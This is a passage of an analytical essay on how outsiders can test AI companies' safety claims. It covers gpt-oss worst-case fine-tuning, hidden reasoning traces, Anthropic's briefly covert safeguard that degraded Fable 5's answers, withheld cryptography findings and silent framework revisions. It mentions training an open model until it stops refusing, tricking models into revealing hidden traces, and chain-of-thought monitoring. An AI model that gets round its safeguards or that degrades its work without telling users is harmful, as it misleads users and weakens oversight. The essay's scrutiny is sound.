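For hacking, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss only with o3, so their results show how capable gpt-oss was but not whether it added anything to what open models could already do. The extra training hardly helped, mainly because the model was bad at managing long tasks. For instance, it gave up too early or misjudged how long a command would take. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75 percent of them, which would be practical only for an attacker who could keep trying unnoticed.

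The training of gpt-oss offers some evidence on whether open models can have lasting safeguards. Before training it, OpenAI cut several biology datasets roughly in half, hoping that the model couldn't reveal what it had never learned. But gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose training data hadn't been cut this way. The cut seems to have achieved very little, though a more drastic one might work better.

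Wallace and colleagues listed most of the study's weaknesses themselves. Their training dataset was small, attackers might build better tools around the model, and most of the biology tests used harmless questions in place of dangerous ones. They also warned that a series of open releases could gradually reach a dangerous level even if no single release was a clear step up, which is the problem of the five companies described above.

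### What the reviewers could and couldn't confirm

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI says it acted on 11. For example, it added training data on correcting laboratory procedures and created a new test from procedures that were not online.

METR (2025) made 17 of the recommendations and thought OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six of its most urgent ones. But METR examined only whether OpenAI had tried hard enough to make the model dangerous, not whether OpenAI should publish the weights. METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account.

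METR's main remaining criticism was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for "High". This matters because o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests. The claim that o3 was below High therefore seemed to depend heavily on the fourth, ProtocolQA, which asks a model to find mistakes in laboratory procedures. Another recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying it measured something the other tests did not.

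When METR raised the problem again, OpenAI said it had set thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but did not share them. Outsiders can therefore check that gpt-oss usually scores below o3, but not whether either model is below OpenAI's thresholds.

### What open weights let outsiders repeat

Because the weights are public, outsiders can check much of this. The larger gpt-oss model runs on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor, which anyone can rent. Researchers can confirm that the released model refuses harmful requests, train it until it stops refusing, and run it on public tests alongside other open models. They can also give the Chinese models the same kind of extra training, an experiment that OpenAI left out.

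Outside researchers can't repeat the whole study, because OpenAI used its own training software and some private data, several of the tests are private, and OpenAI sensibly did not release the dangerous versions of the model. If an outside team tried to make gpt-oss dangerous and its model scored lower than OpenAI's, that would be only weak evidence that OpenAI overestimated the worst case, because the team might just be worse at training models. If its model scored much higher, OpenAI's estimate was too low.

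Nobody outside OpenAI could do the same with o3, because outsiders could not retrain it as they liked. Open weights therefore make a company's safety claims easier to check, which is a point in Meta's favor.

### Chinese models and the shrinking gap

Chinese companies lead in open models, and American companies have begun to treat this as a reason to publish their own weights. Meta released a model with 816 billion parameters on October 15, 2026, announcing it in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Anyone with enough hardware can check the claim in the title by running the model against other American open-weight models. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) describes software for training it further, so outsiders could also attempt a worst-case test like OpenAI's. But Muse Spark Open has about seven times as many parameters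 as gpt-oss-120b, so it would be much more expensive to retrain.

Amazon followed on December 1 with Ergo, which it presented as an American alternative to Chinese models. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), Ergo passed 65 percent of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, and Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85 percent at ten times the cost. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests.

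On November 20, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies that use Chinese open models. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) says they called this use a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They want to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and build up American open models.

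The chairs are worried about dependence on a foreign supplier, while OpenAI was worried about attackers who retrain a model. An American open model might reduce that dependence if companies such as Airbnb switch to it, but criminals can misuse it as easily as a Chinese one, and they gain a better tool if it outperforms the Chinese models. The need for an American open model may be a good reason to release one, but it isn't evidence against the claim that open weights help attackers.

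How far open models trail closed ones affects both sides' arguments. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. That estimate is more than a year old and concerns general ability, so the gap in hacking ability could now be larger or smaller. If that gap is still a matter of months, some open models may already be about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, which OpenAI rated High for cyber risk in April 2026.

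If open models lag closed ones by only a short time, the case for keeping a model closed is weaker, but an open release near the frontier could be the one that gives attackers an equivalent model without lasting safeguards. The gpt-oss study is out of date as a guide to current models. It found that one open model was below High in 2025, and Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued.

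New releases need new tests, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) reports that most evaluations still don't compare open models systematically with existing tools and closed models. It adds that a comparison on release day can't settle how much harm will follow, because users may later train the model to do more. It recommends the most intensive testing, including an outside audit, for any open model that surpasses the best closed ones.

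### What Meta's change of course shows

Meta has been on both sides of the dispute. Zuckerberg wrote a letter in favor of open models, but a year later, on July 30, 2025, he wrote in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* that AI far beyond human ability would "raise novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He named no threat, test or threshold. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*, took the post as a sign that Meta might soon publish less.

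Meta then concentrated on closed models for about a year. On August 10, 2026, it published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model small enough for a personal computer, and promised to publish the weights of a version of the more powerful Muse Spark within weeks. In an essay released the same day, Zuckerberg warned against leaving advanced AI in the hands of a few companies, institutions or governments, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (2026). Meta published those weights in October. That same week, its *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* announced the company's most capable models yet, which Meta offered only through its own services.

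One explanation is that Meta thought the risk had risen. That would fit the wording of the 2025 post and Meta's decision to keep its strongest models closed. Meta's return to open weights in 2026 is harder to explain this way. Meta says Muse Spark Open is more capable than any earlier American open model, including Meta's own, so a rise in risk doesn't explain why it was safe to publish if weaker models called for caution in 2025.

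Chinese companies had published strong models in the meantime, so Meta could have argued that releasing an equally strong one would add less risk than before. But Meta gave a different reason. Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands* quotes Zuckerberg as saying that Meta would resume open releases "now that Meta Superintelligence Labs are up and running". That reason is about Meta's organization and has no bearing on what attackers can do.

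The other explanation is that Meta's business strategy changed. In his 2024 letter, Zuckerberg wrote that selling access to models wasn't Meta's business, so publishing them didn't cut into its revenue. An article in Jewish World Review reports that the Llama models disappointed Silicon Valley, and that Meta hired a new team and gave priority to models it could keep private and charge for. Once Meta was charging for models, giving the best one away would have cost it money. This explains both the retreat and why Meta published Muse Spark's weights just as it had something better to sell.

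The 2025 post doesn't name specific dangers, but this is only weak evidence for the business explanation, because companies often announce a general worry before they have worked out a rule. Suppose a company truly worried about risk would leave out the details 40 percent of the time, and a company with commercial reasons would do so 80 percent of the time. Someone who first thought the two explanations equally likely should then put the chance of the risk explanation at one in three.

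Both explanations could also be partly true. Meta's researchers may have had real concerns that were easier to act on once openness had become expensive. Its rivals may also have mixed motives. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic sell closed models and have lobbied the American government for help against Chinese competitors that publish open models or train on the outputs of existing ones.

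On the public evidence, the business explanation accounts for more of what Meta did, but dated test results could change that. The risk explanation would become much stronger if Meta put Muse Spark and Muse Wonder through the same worst-case training and only Muse Wonder crossed a threshold that Meta had written down beforehand. A case in which safety and profit were reasons for different choices would also help. For instance, Meta might withhold a model it had no hope of selling, or it might publish a model because it had passed the tests, even though it was still earning well.

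None of this affects whether Zuckerberg was right in 2024 that wide inspection makes models safer. The faults outsiders find in Muse Spark Open, and what they manage to train it to do, will be better evidence on that question than Meta's statements about its reasons.

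## Test the reasons given for withholding information

Outsiders can look for faults in Muse Spark Open because Meta published it. When a company says something is too dangerous to publish, outsiders usually can't check that claim because the evidence is in the withheld material. A company that has found a way to break a bank's encryption and a company that has found nothing could both say their results are too dangerous to share.

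Still, the reason may be true, and outsiders can learn something about it without learning the secret.

### Four questions to ask about a secret

One test of a safety reason is whether the withheld information is dangerous. A report on a software flaw might contain working attack code, the name of the program, the date of discovery and the number of similar flaws. The code helps an attacker immediately and the name shows where to look, but the date and the number are of little use. If a company withholds all four for safety, its reason covers about half of them. The same test applies to redactions in an outside evaluator's report, or to a model released with no system card.

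*Could a summary or a trusted reader replace publication?* On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published theoretical attacks on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to withstand quantum computers. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the company first showed the results to the US government and the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a group of outside cryptographers. Such readers are more useful if the company didn't choose them and can't stop them from disagreeing in public.

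Sometimes a company can prove that an attack works without explaining how. In July, Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that the attack takes only a few hours on a weakened version of HAWK, so anyone with the code can confirm that it recovers secret keys and signs messages. If Anthropic had wanted to keep the code private, outsiders could have supplied the public keys and asked for forged signatures. Attacks that only save some computing time are harder to demonstrate. A machine-checked proof helps, but an expert still has to confirm that the theorem matches the company's claim.

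*Is there a date for release?* Security researchers commonly give a software maker about 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing the details. If an AI company also sets a date, outsiders can check whether it keeps its word. Some information has no sensible release date, such as a recipe for a dangerous virus, which will still be dangerous in ten years.

If a rival publishes the same information, withholding it achieves less. If no harm has been reported, the danger may also be smaller than the company thinks, but as with GPT-2, this is only weak evidence.

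### Hidden reasoning traces

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a *reasoning trace* or chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI hid the traces of its o1 model in September 2024 and showed users a summary. In *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, the company named three factors in this decision: "user experience, competitive advantage, and the option to pursue the chain of thought monitoring".

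OpenAI used "monitoring" to mean reading the traces for signs that a model was, for example, manipulating a user. It argued that this works only if the model can reason freely, so it couldn't train the traces to follow its content rules. It also didn't want to make "an unaligned chain of thought directly visible to users". A company can monitor traces that its users also read, so the case for hiding them depends on the further claim that traces without that training are unfit for users to see.

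DeepSeek's R1 showed its full reasoning traces in January 2025. A month later, Anthropic made Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces "visible in raw form", partly because this made it "easier to understand and check its answers". Anthropic warned that attackers might use the traces to get around safeguards, and it called the feature a research preview. With Claude 4 in May 2025, Anthropic began using a smaller model to "condense lengthy thought processes". It said only about 5 percent of traces were long enough to need this, and customers who wanted the raw text could contact its sales team. In its developer documentation, Anthropic gave another reason for the summaries, "preventing misuse".

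| Reason | Who gave it | What would check it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | OpenAI, for hiding | Whether traces become less honest when users can see them, which researchers can study in open models |
| User experience | OpenAI, for hiding | A trial in which some users see traces and others don't |
| Competitive advantage | OpenAI, for hiding | Whether models trained on traces improve more than models trained on answers alone |
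| Checking answers | Anthropic, for showing | Whether users catch more errors with the trace, and whether the trace reflects how the model reached its answer |
| Length | Anthropic, for summaries | The share of traces that the company condenses |
| Preventing misuse | Anthropic, for summaries | Whether attackers do better with raw traces than with summaries |

The commercial reason has the best public evidence. DeepSeek trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples generated largely with R1, many of which included traces. One 32-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 72.6 percent on a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 47 percent for a model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained by trial and error. This shows that a strong reasoning model's output is valuable to anyone building another, though it doesn't separate the effect of the traces from that of the answers.

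The evidence on user experience is less favorable to OpenAI. DeepSeek's app topped Apple's American download chart within days of R1's release, so visible traces didn't drive people away, though the app being free may have helped. In February 2025, OpenAI began showing more detailed summaries of its o3-mini model's reasoning. In August it published gpt-oss. Anyone running the model can read its raw traces, but OpenAI advised developers not to show them to ordinary users. That advice is consistent with OpenAI's worry about unfiltered text, but the release makes it hard to argue that raw traces are too dangerous for anyone outside the company to see.

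Hiding traces doesn't fully prevent copying. In January 2025, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen signs of DeepSeek training on its models' outputs, a practice called *distillation*. If so, DeepSeek did this while o1's raw traces were hidden. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* also reported large-scale attempts to copy Claude and gave a safety reason for blocking them: the copies could come out "without the appropriate safeguards".

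Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, doubted part of this in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. He argued that Anthropic had not published enough facts about the copying or explained why it couldn't stop it from happening. He guessed that Chinese companies trick models into revealing their hidden traces, and that a complete fix would make the models less intelligent. Anthropic could answer much of this criticism by publishing how many accounts it had blocked, how it identified their owners and how many of their requests sought traces. Most of that information would be of little use to copiers, though knowing how Anthropic identified the owners might help them.

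### Committing to a document without showing it

A company can prove later that it already had a document today, without showing it to anyone in the meantime. It does this with a *hash function*, which turns any file into a short fingerprint. With SHA-256, a common hash function, the fingerprint of "hello" starts with 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" with 185f8db3. There is no publicly known practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

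Suppose a company writes a document describing a software flaw on April 7 and publishes the document's fingerprint the same day. In September, after the software maker has repaired the flaw, the company publishes the document. Anyone can run the hash function on it and compare the result with the fingerprint from April. If the two match, the document existed by April 7 and the company hasn't changed it since.

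The company should add a long random string to the document before calculating its fingerprint. If the document contained only the name of one of 10,000 programs, an outsider could calculate the fingerprint of every name in less than a second and see which one matched.

A matching fingerprint doesn't prove that the flaw was serious, or even that the document is correct. A company could also publish 100 fingerprints and release only the 5 documents that turn out to be impressive. It should therefore say in advance when it will release each document, and outsiders should count those it doesn't release.

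Anthropic used this method in April 2026 when it announced Mythos Preview. It published hashes for many flaws that software makers had not yet repaired, and it promised to reveal the details after the repairs. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* says the model found "thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities", meaning flaws that the software's makers didn't know about, but it doesn't say how many of the hashes Anthropic has opened. That count matters because the hashes may cover only a small part of the claim. If there were 5,000 flaws and Anthropic had opened 40 documents, outsiders could inspect less than 1 percent of the flaws.

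### The safeguard that Fable 5's users couldn't see

Companies can also withhold information from a user during a conversation. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it announced that the classifiers would pass requests on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation to Claude Opus 4.8. It promised, "Users will be informed whenever this occurs."

The announcement didn't mention a fourth safeguard, which limited help with building the most advanced language models. Anthropic described it in the system card, which ran to 319 pages according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). In a passage that Lambert quotes, Anthropic wrote that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make the model less effective, for instance by altering the user's prompt or steering the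 model's internal activity. Anthropic had therefore disclosed the policy to anyone who read that far, but users couldn't tell when it affected them.

Anthropic said it was worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without "commensurate safeguards". But its measure depended on the subject of a request, so it would have treated careful and reckless developers the same. That made it broader than the stated reason, though Anthropic may have had no practical way to tell these developers apart.

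The original system card, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's review, also called *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations. Those organizations could still have a large share of their requests affected. The share could be up to 30 percent if they produced 0.1 percent of all traffic, but at most 3 percent if they produced 1 percent.

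Nobody outside Anthropic could check the estimate, because users couldn't count interventions they didn't see. The secrecy also made the model harder to test, because a researcher who gave Fable 5 a set of AI engineering problems would not have known whether a poor answer came from the model's lack of ability or from Anthropic's intervention.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called this "secret sabotage". In a post that Goldman quoted, he wrote that it greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Lambert wrote that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him is "categorically misaligned AI". He accepted Anthropic's right to use the visible filters, but asked why it didn't use one for AI research too. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its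 best model for its own frontier research while hindering everyone else's.

Howard's objection is a strong reason to suspect a commercial motive, but it doesn't prove one, because a company that believed it was safer than its rivals would also want to slow them down while continuing its own work. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz considers the restriction legitimate even if the motive was partly competitive, but calls hiding it a serious mistake. He separates two questions that some critics treated as one: whether Anthropic could limit what it sold, and whether it could do so without telling the buyer.

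Anthropic reversed the second decision within about a day, and a spokesperson told Fortune, "We made the wrong tradeoff." *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) includes a fuller explanation. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, and that making it robust takes time. It said an invisible safeguard could be narrower, which let the company launch quickly and block few harmless requests.

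That is a sensible technical argument, since someone who sees each block can keep rewording a request until it gets through. But it is mainly an argument about speed, because Anthropic could have delayed the launch or launched with a visible filter that blocked too much, as it did for biology. It has now chosen the second option and warned that users may see more false alarms.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records the reversal in a changelog dated June 11. The section on AI development now describes a visible switch to an Opus model, as happens with the other subjects. Anthropic also removed a footnote about how the hidden safeguards affected the model's alignment, but kept some discussion of the original version. Developers who use Fable 5 through the API also get a reason when it refuses a flagged request, so they can now count the interventions in their own traffic. Lambert praised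 the quick change but said it didn't fully restore trust.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described the attack on HAWK and another on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected any system in use. By late November, people were speculating that AI companies had made more dangerous discoveries and were keeping them secret. Cook's *Cryptography in the Age of AI* (2026) gave a reason to suspect that the companies weren't withholding encryption breakthroughs.

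On December 2, American security agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They said the findings "aren't an immediate threat to the public" and don't affect the American government's post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. They also said the findings are unrelated to the lattice papers.

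The companies restricted access to the findings, didn't name the affected systems, and said they were "not publishing our methods or exact discovery timelines". Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the government has said whether the weaknesses merely undermine some mathematical assumptions or break the systems completely.

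#### How the four questions apply

The methods are probably the dangerous part, since an attacker could try to use them. The names of the affected systems are a harder case, because attackers could use them to decide where to look, but a hospital or a bank could also use them to decide what to replace first. The discovery dates seem the least dangerous, though they might help a rival work out which model made the discovery. An outsider would also need the dates to check the companies' claim that they "promptly reported" the weaknesses.

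At least one trusted reader, the government, has seen the companies' disclosures, but it isn't neutral. The National Security Agency (NSA) protects American systems but also breaks foreign codes, so it may have its own reasons for keeping a weakness secret. Independent cryptographers reviewed the lattice papers, but the joint statement doesn't say that any have reviewed these findings.

The statement gives no date for publishing the details, but it says both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. That will take money and effort, so the plan suggests they take the problem seriously. It doesn't show how bad the weaknesses are, because the government had asked everyone to hurry and quantum computers were already a reason to move.

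Two companies found weaknesses separately, so another rival might do the same. If both found the same weakness, any company with similar models could probably find it too, but we can't tell from the statement whether they did.

Anthropic's record offers some support for the safety reason. It published the July and November results, which threatened no system in practical use, and withheld the ones that concern systems people rely on. A company that wanted only publicity would have had more reason to publish the results Anthropic withheld.

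Outsiders can also learn from the government's instructions. Matishak and Martin report that the NSA, in its guidance, suggests 3,072-bit RSA, a version of a very widely used encryption method, as a stopgap for systems that can't be upgraded yet. The agency would be unlikely to recommend it for sensitive networks if it knew of a practical attack on RSA at that size. This is evidence against online rumors that RSA was badly compromised or broken, though it is weaker evidence about the smaller versions that many websites use.

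Secrecy also caused harm. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that cryptocurrency prices plunged as investors tried to make sense of the warnings. One American official felt it necessary to say, "Bank accounts are not being drained."

#### Did the NSA ask for a pause?

The New York Times reported on December 3 that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The agency also wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinates with it, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). Neither the agency nor the companies had publicly confirmed or denied the report by December 4.

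VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reported that the administration had asked for a pause, and said it was unclear whether every company had agreed. In his account, the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. This sounds more alarming than the joint statement, but both could be accurate, because the companies never said what period "immediate" covers.

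The joint statement mentions no request and announces no pause. On December 8, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported that the agency was disputing the reports. Because those reports relied on unnamed sources, outsiders can't tell exactly what the NSA asked for. Releasing the written request, if one exists, would settle most of the question without revealing any mathematics.

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award for her work on cryptography, argued against slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026), she supports careful disclosure when a discovery threatens systems in use, but argues that cryptography became strong through decades of open attempts to break it and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Fortune disclosed that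 she co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products. Readers can still judge her argument because it doesn't depend on facts that only she knows.

Her argument is persuasive against a complete halt, which would leave defenders waiting for someone else to find the next weakness, but less so against confining the work to a small team. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the research. Such a theft would help an adversary however good the researchers' intentions were. How serious this risk is depends on the companies' security, which outsiders also can't inspect.

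#### What nobody outside can check yet

| Claim | Who can check it now | What would let others check |
|---|---|---|
| The weaknesses are real | The companies and the government | Publication, a demonstration or review by independent cryptographers |
| They are no immediate threat | The companies and the government | The computing power an attack would need |
| They don't affect the post-quantum standards | The companies and perhaps the government | The names of the affected systems and the mathematics involved |
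| The companies found them separately | The companies | Dated research records from both |
| They reported them promptly | The companies and the government | The dates of discovery and disclosure |
| They will move their systems by mid-2027 | Nobody until then | Tests of their public websites, and an audit of their internal systems |

The joint statement contains no hashes. Each company could still publish a hash of its full write-up with a random string added, then release the write-up and the string once most systems have moved to the new standards. The hash would give attackers no useful details, and the later release would show exactly what the company had written by the date it published the hash. It would not show when the company discovered the weakness, so readers would still need the dates to check whether the company reported it promptly.

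## Compare what companies promised with what they published and changed

Outsiders can't yet check most of what Anthropic and OpenAI said about cryptography in December 2026, because the evidence is private. Promises to publish are much easier to check. If a company said it would release a safety report with each major model, anyone can look for the report. A reader needs only to compare the exact words of the promise, the model's release date, and the document the company published, with its date.

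### Three system cards from 2025

In July 2023, Google, OpenAI and several other companies promised the White House a report on every major public release more powerful than the state of the art at the time. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, Google, Elon Musk's xAI and others promised to be open about their safety tests, unless that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Nolan and Kahn (2025) set out both promises in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*.

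Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a system card. On April 2, a spokesperson said one was "forthcoming". Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated April 16, about three weeks after the release. It was six pages long, and a governance expert quoted in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) called it "meager" and "worrisome". A longer report appeared in late June.

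Google explained that it had released only a preview and would publish a detailed report once the 2.5 series was "generally available". But the White House promise concerned public releases, and the public could already use the preview. In August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking the Seoul promise (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). They asked it to treat a model as deployed from the day the public can use it. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments. The passages that Nolan and Kahn quote set no deadline, so Google could argue that it kept its promises late. This is a weak defense, because a safety report is most useful before people start to rely on the model.

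The companies had also promised in Seoul to explain how governments and other outsiders take part in assessing risk. In April, Google did not answer when Nolan and Kahn asked whether the British AI Security Institute had tested the model. In August, Google said the institute had. Naming a tester seems unlikely to help an attacker, though the testing may not have been finished in April.

Google seems to have done better since. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists the Gemini 3 Pro card as last updated on November 18, 2025, the day the model launched, so the card was available by then.

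OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on April 14, 2025, and published no system card for it. A spokesperson said this was because GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model", according to a TechCrunch report reposted by AllSides (2025). OpenAI argued that its reasoning models, such as o3, did better on many benchmarks. Exempting GPT-4.1 on these grounds is a fair reading of the White House promise, which covered only models more powerful than the state of the art.

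However, a less capable model can also be less safe. When Anthropic tested OpenAI's models that summer, GPT-4.1 was much more willing than o3 to help with misuse, which is the kind of thing a card should report. The label is also hard for outsiders to dispute, because OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives an internal body, the Safety Advisory Group, the final say on whether the framework covers a model in unclear cases.

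xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a card and without giving a reason. It did not reply to questions from Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said that it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but gave no results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the omission "reckless". Boaz Barak of OpenAI pointed out that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek customarily publish cards, according to Futurism's *Ring The Alarm*.

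Anyone could confirm that the card was missing, so it hardly matters that both critics worked for rivals that gain if xAI looks careless. But Barak's employer had released GPT-4.1 without a card three months earlier, so the custom of publishing one had exceptions.

| Model | Released | Card | Company's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Late March 2025 | Six pages on April 16, longer report in late June | It was a preview |
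| GPT-4.1 | April 14, 2025 | None | It was not a frontier model |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | None at release | None given |

In August, xAI published its first model card and a risk management framework. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* criticized the framework for doing very little to reduce risk. By December, Mamirov and colleagues rated xAI's documentation about 80 percent complete, among the best of any company. They had three language models judge whether public documents covered each topic in detail, only mentioned it or left it out. A company can therefore score well even if its documents came late or its tests were poor.

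### How to compare two versions of a safety framework

Companies also rewrite their promises. A *safety framework* is a company's standing policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework.

To compare two versions, a reader can list every commitment in the earlier one and look for its counterpart in the later one. The reader can then mark each commitment as kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or moved to another document, and list any new commitments separately.

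Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, applied this method to seven developers and called a change *material* if it altered at least one of these:

- what the commitment covers
- the threshold or event that triggers it
- who has to act
- how strongly it binds the company
- what the company will disclose
- what follows from a test result

The fourth of these depends on exact wording. "We will" is a stronger commitment than "we aim to", which is stronger than "we may". Zhu also treats items listed after "including" as part of the promise, so dropping one is a material change, while dropping an item listed after "for example" is not.

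| Framework | Earlier commitment | Later version | Mark | Did the company say so? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2025 to 2026 | Not to release a model with "high" risk | Release it if safeguards bring the risk down to moderate | Weakened | Yes |
| Microsoft, 2025 to 2026 | Discuss improvements every six months | At least every twelve months | Weakened | Partly: it mentioned "adjusting" the schedule |
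| OpenAI, 2023 to 2025 | Keep enabling access for outside researchers and governments | Outside evaluation at OpenAI's discretion | Weakened | No |
| Anthropic, 2025 to 2026 | Keep a list of capabilities that may need stronger safeguards | Nothing | Removed | No |
| Anthropic, 2025 to 2026 | Plan security audits, with details | A less specific passage in a separate compliance document | Moved | No |

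It can be hard to tell whether a company moved a commitment or removed it. In April 2025, OpenAI took persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework and said it would handle the risk through its usage rules and by monitoring misuse. Thirteen months later, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* listed "harmful manipulation", including election interference, as a risk. A reader who compared only the two versions of the Preparedness Framework would miss this. But no such document existed for more than a year, so it is more accurate to say that OpenAI removed the commitment and later partly restored it than that OpenAI moved it.

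Readers should also save their own copies. Zhu found nine cases in which a company had replaced a file without changing its version number. Most of the edits were trivial, but one that Meta made in March 2025 narrowed its framework so that it no longer covered models that merely match the most capable existing ones. Anthropic has a detailed list of changes for its compliance document, but it has withdrawn the three earlier versions, so readers can't check the list against them.

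### How much of the change companies announce

Zhu's main measure, the *silent revision rate*, is the share of material changes that a company did not announce. Companies often mention changes vaguely, so the rate has two versions. Under the strict standard, a change counts as announced only if a reader of the company's own account would learn what changed and in which direction. Under the lenient standard, a vague mention is enough.

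Anthropic revised its policy from version 3.0 to 3.1 in April 2026. Of 61 commitments, 56 stayed the same, four became weaker and one was new, which makes five material changes. Anthropic published a *redline*, a copy with every edit marked, which shows all five. The rate is therefore 0 out of 5 under either standard.

A reader who had only the two short summaries that Anthropic published with the redline would be able to fully identify three of the five changes. The summaries mention a fourth, about how Anthropic uses internal feedback on its risk reports, but don't make clear whether the commitment became stronger or weaker. They leave out the fifth, which affects when a risk report has to cover a model used only inside the company. The strict rate, which counts the unclear change as missed, would be 2 out of 5, or 40 percent. The lenient rate, which doesn't, would be 1 out of 5, or 20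 percent. The redline isn't perfect either, because readers have to work out which of its 15 marked passages matter.

Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions. Companies gave some account of eight revisions, which contained 392 material changes. They fully identified 140 of the changes, mentioned 134 vaguely and left out 118. The share omitted is therefore 64 percent if vague mentions count as omissions (the strict rate) and 30 percent if they don't (the lenient rate). Neither rate includes the other four revisions, all xAI's, because xAI gave no account of them, so a company that explains nothing avoids a bad score even though its readers are worse off.

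A long explanation isn't necessarily informative. Anthropic explained version 3.0 in about 14,000 words, and its strict rate was 67 percent. Google DeepMind explained one of its revisions in 358 words and did better, at 48 percent. Companies that listed more separate changes tended to have lower rates, but eight revisions are too few to be sure of the pattern.

Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75 percent weakened, removed or moved a commitment. Companies also added 173 new commitments, and counting these lowers the share to 48 percent. Companies described changes that weakened, removed or moved a commitment less clearly than changes that strengthened one, but they were almost as likely to mention them. Under the strict standard, 70 percent of the first group were silent, compared with 52 percent of the second. Under the lenient standard, the figures were 33 and 30 percent.

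The study has serious limits. Zhu wrote the coding rules and settled the disputed cases, and no other human coded the changes independently. Claude models did the first round of coding and all the reliability checks, and Claude's maker, Anthropic, is one of the companies in the study. On a sample of fifty, two other Claude models agreed with Zhu only moderately about whether a company had announced a change, mentioned it vaguely or left it out. Their agreement was about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, below the 0.667 usually required for even tentative conclusions.

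Rechecking the disputed cases also cut the lenient rate from 53 percent to about 30 but hardly changed the strict rate. The strict rate is therefore more reliable, though it also depends on what counts as one change. It falls to 49 percent if a whole section of a framework counts as one unit. Zhu doesn't claim that the companies meant to hide anything. Whoever writes the list of changes may remember the new promises better than the old ones.

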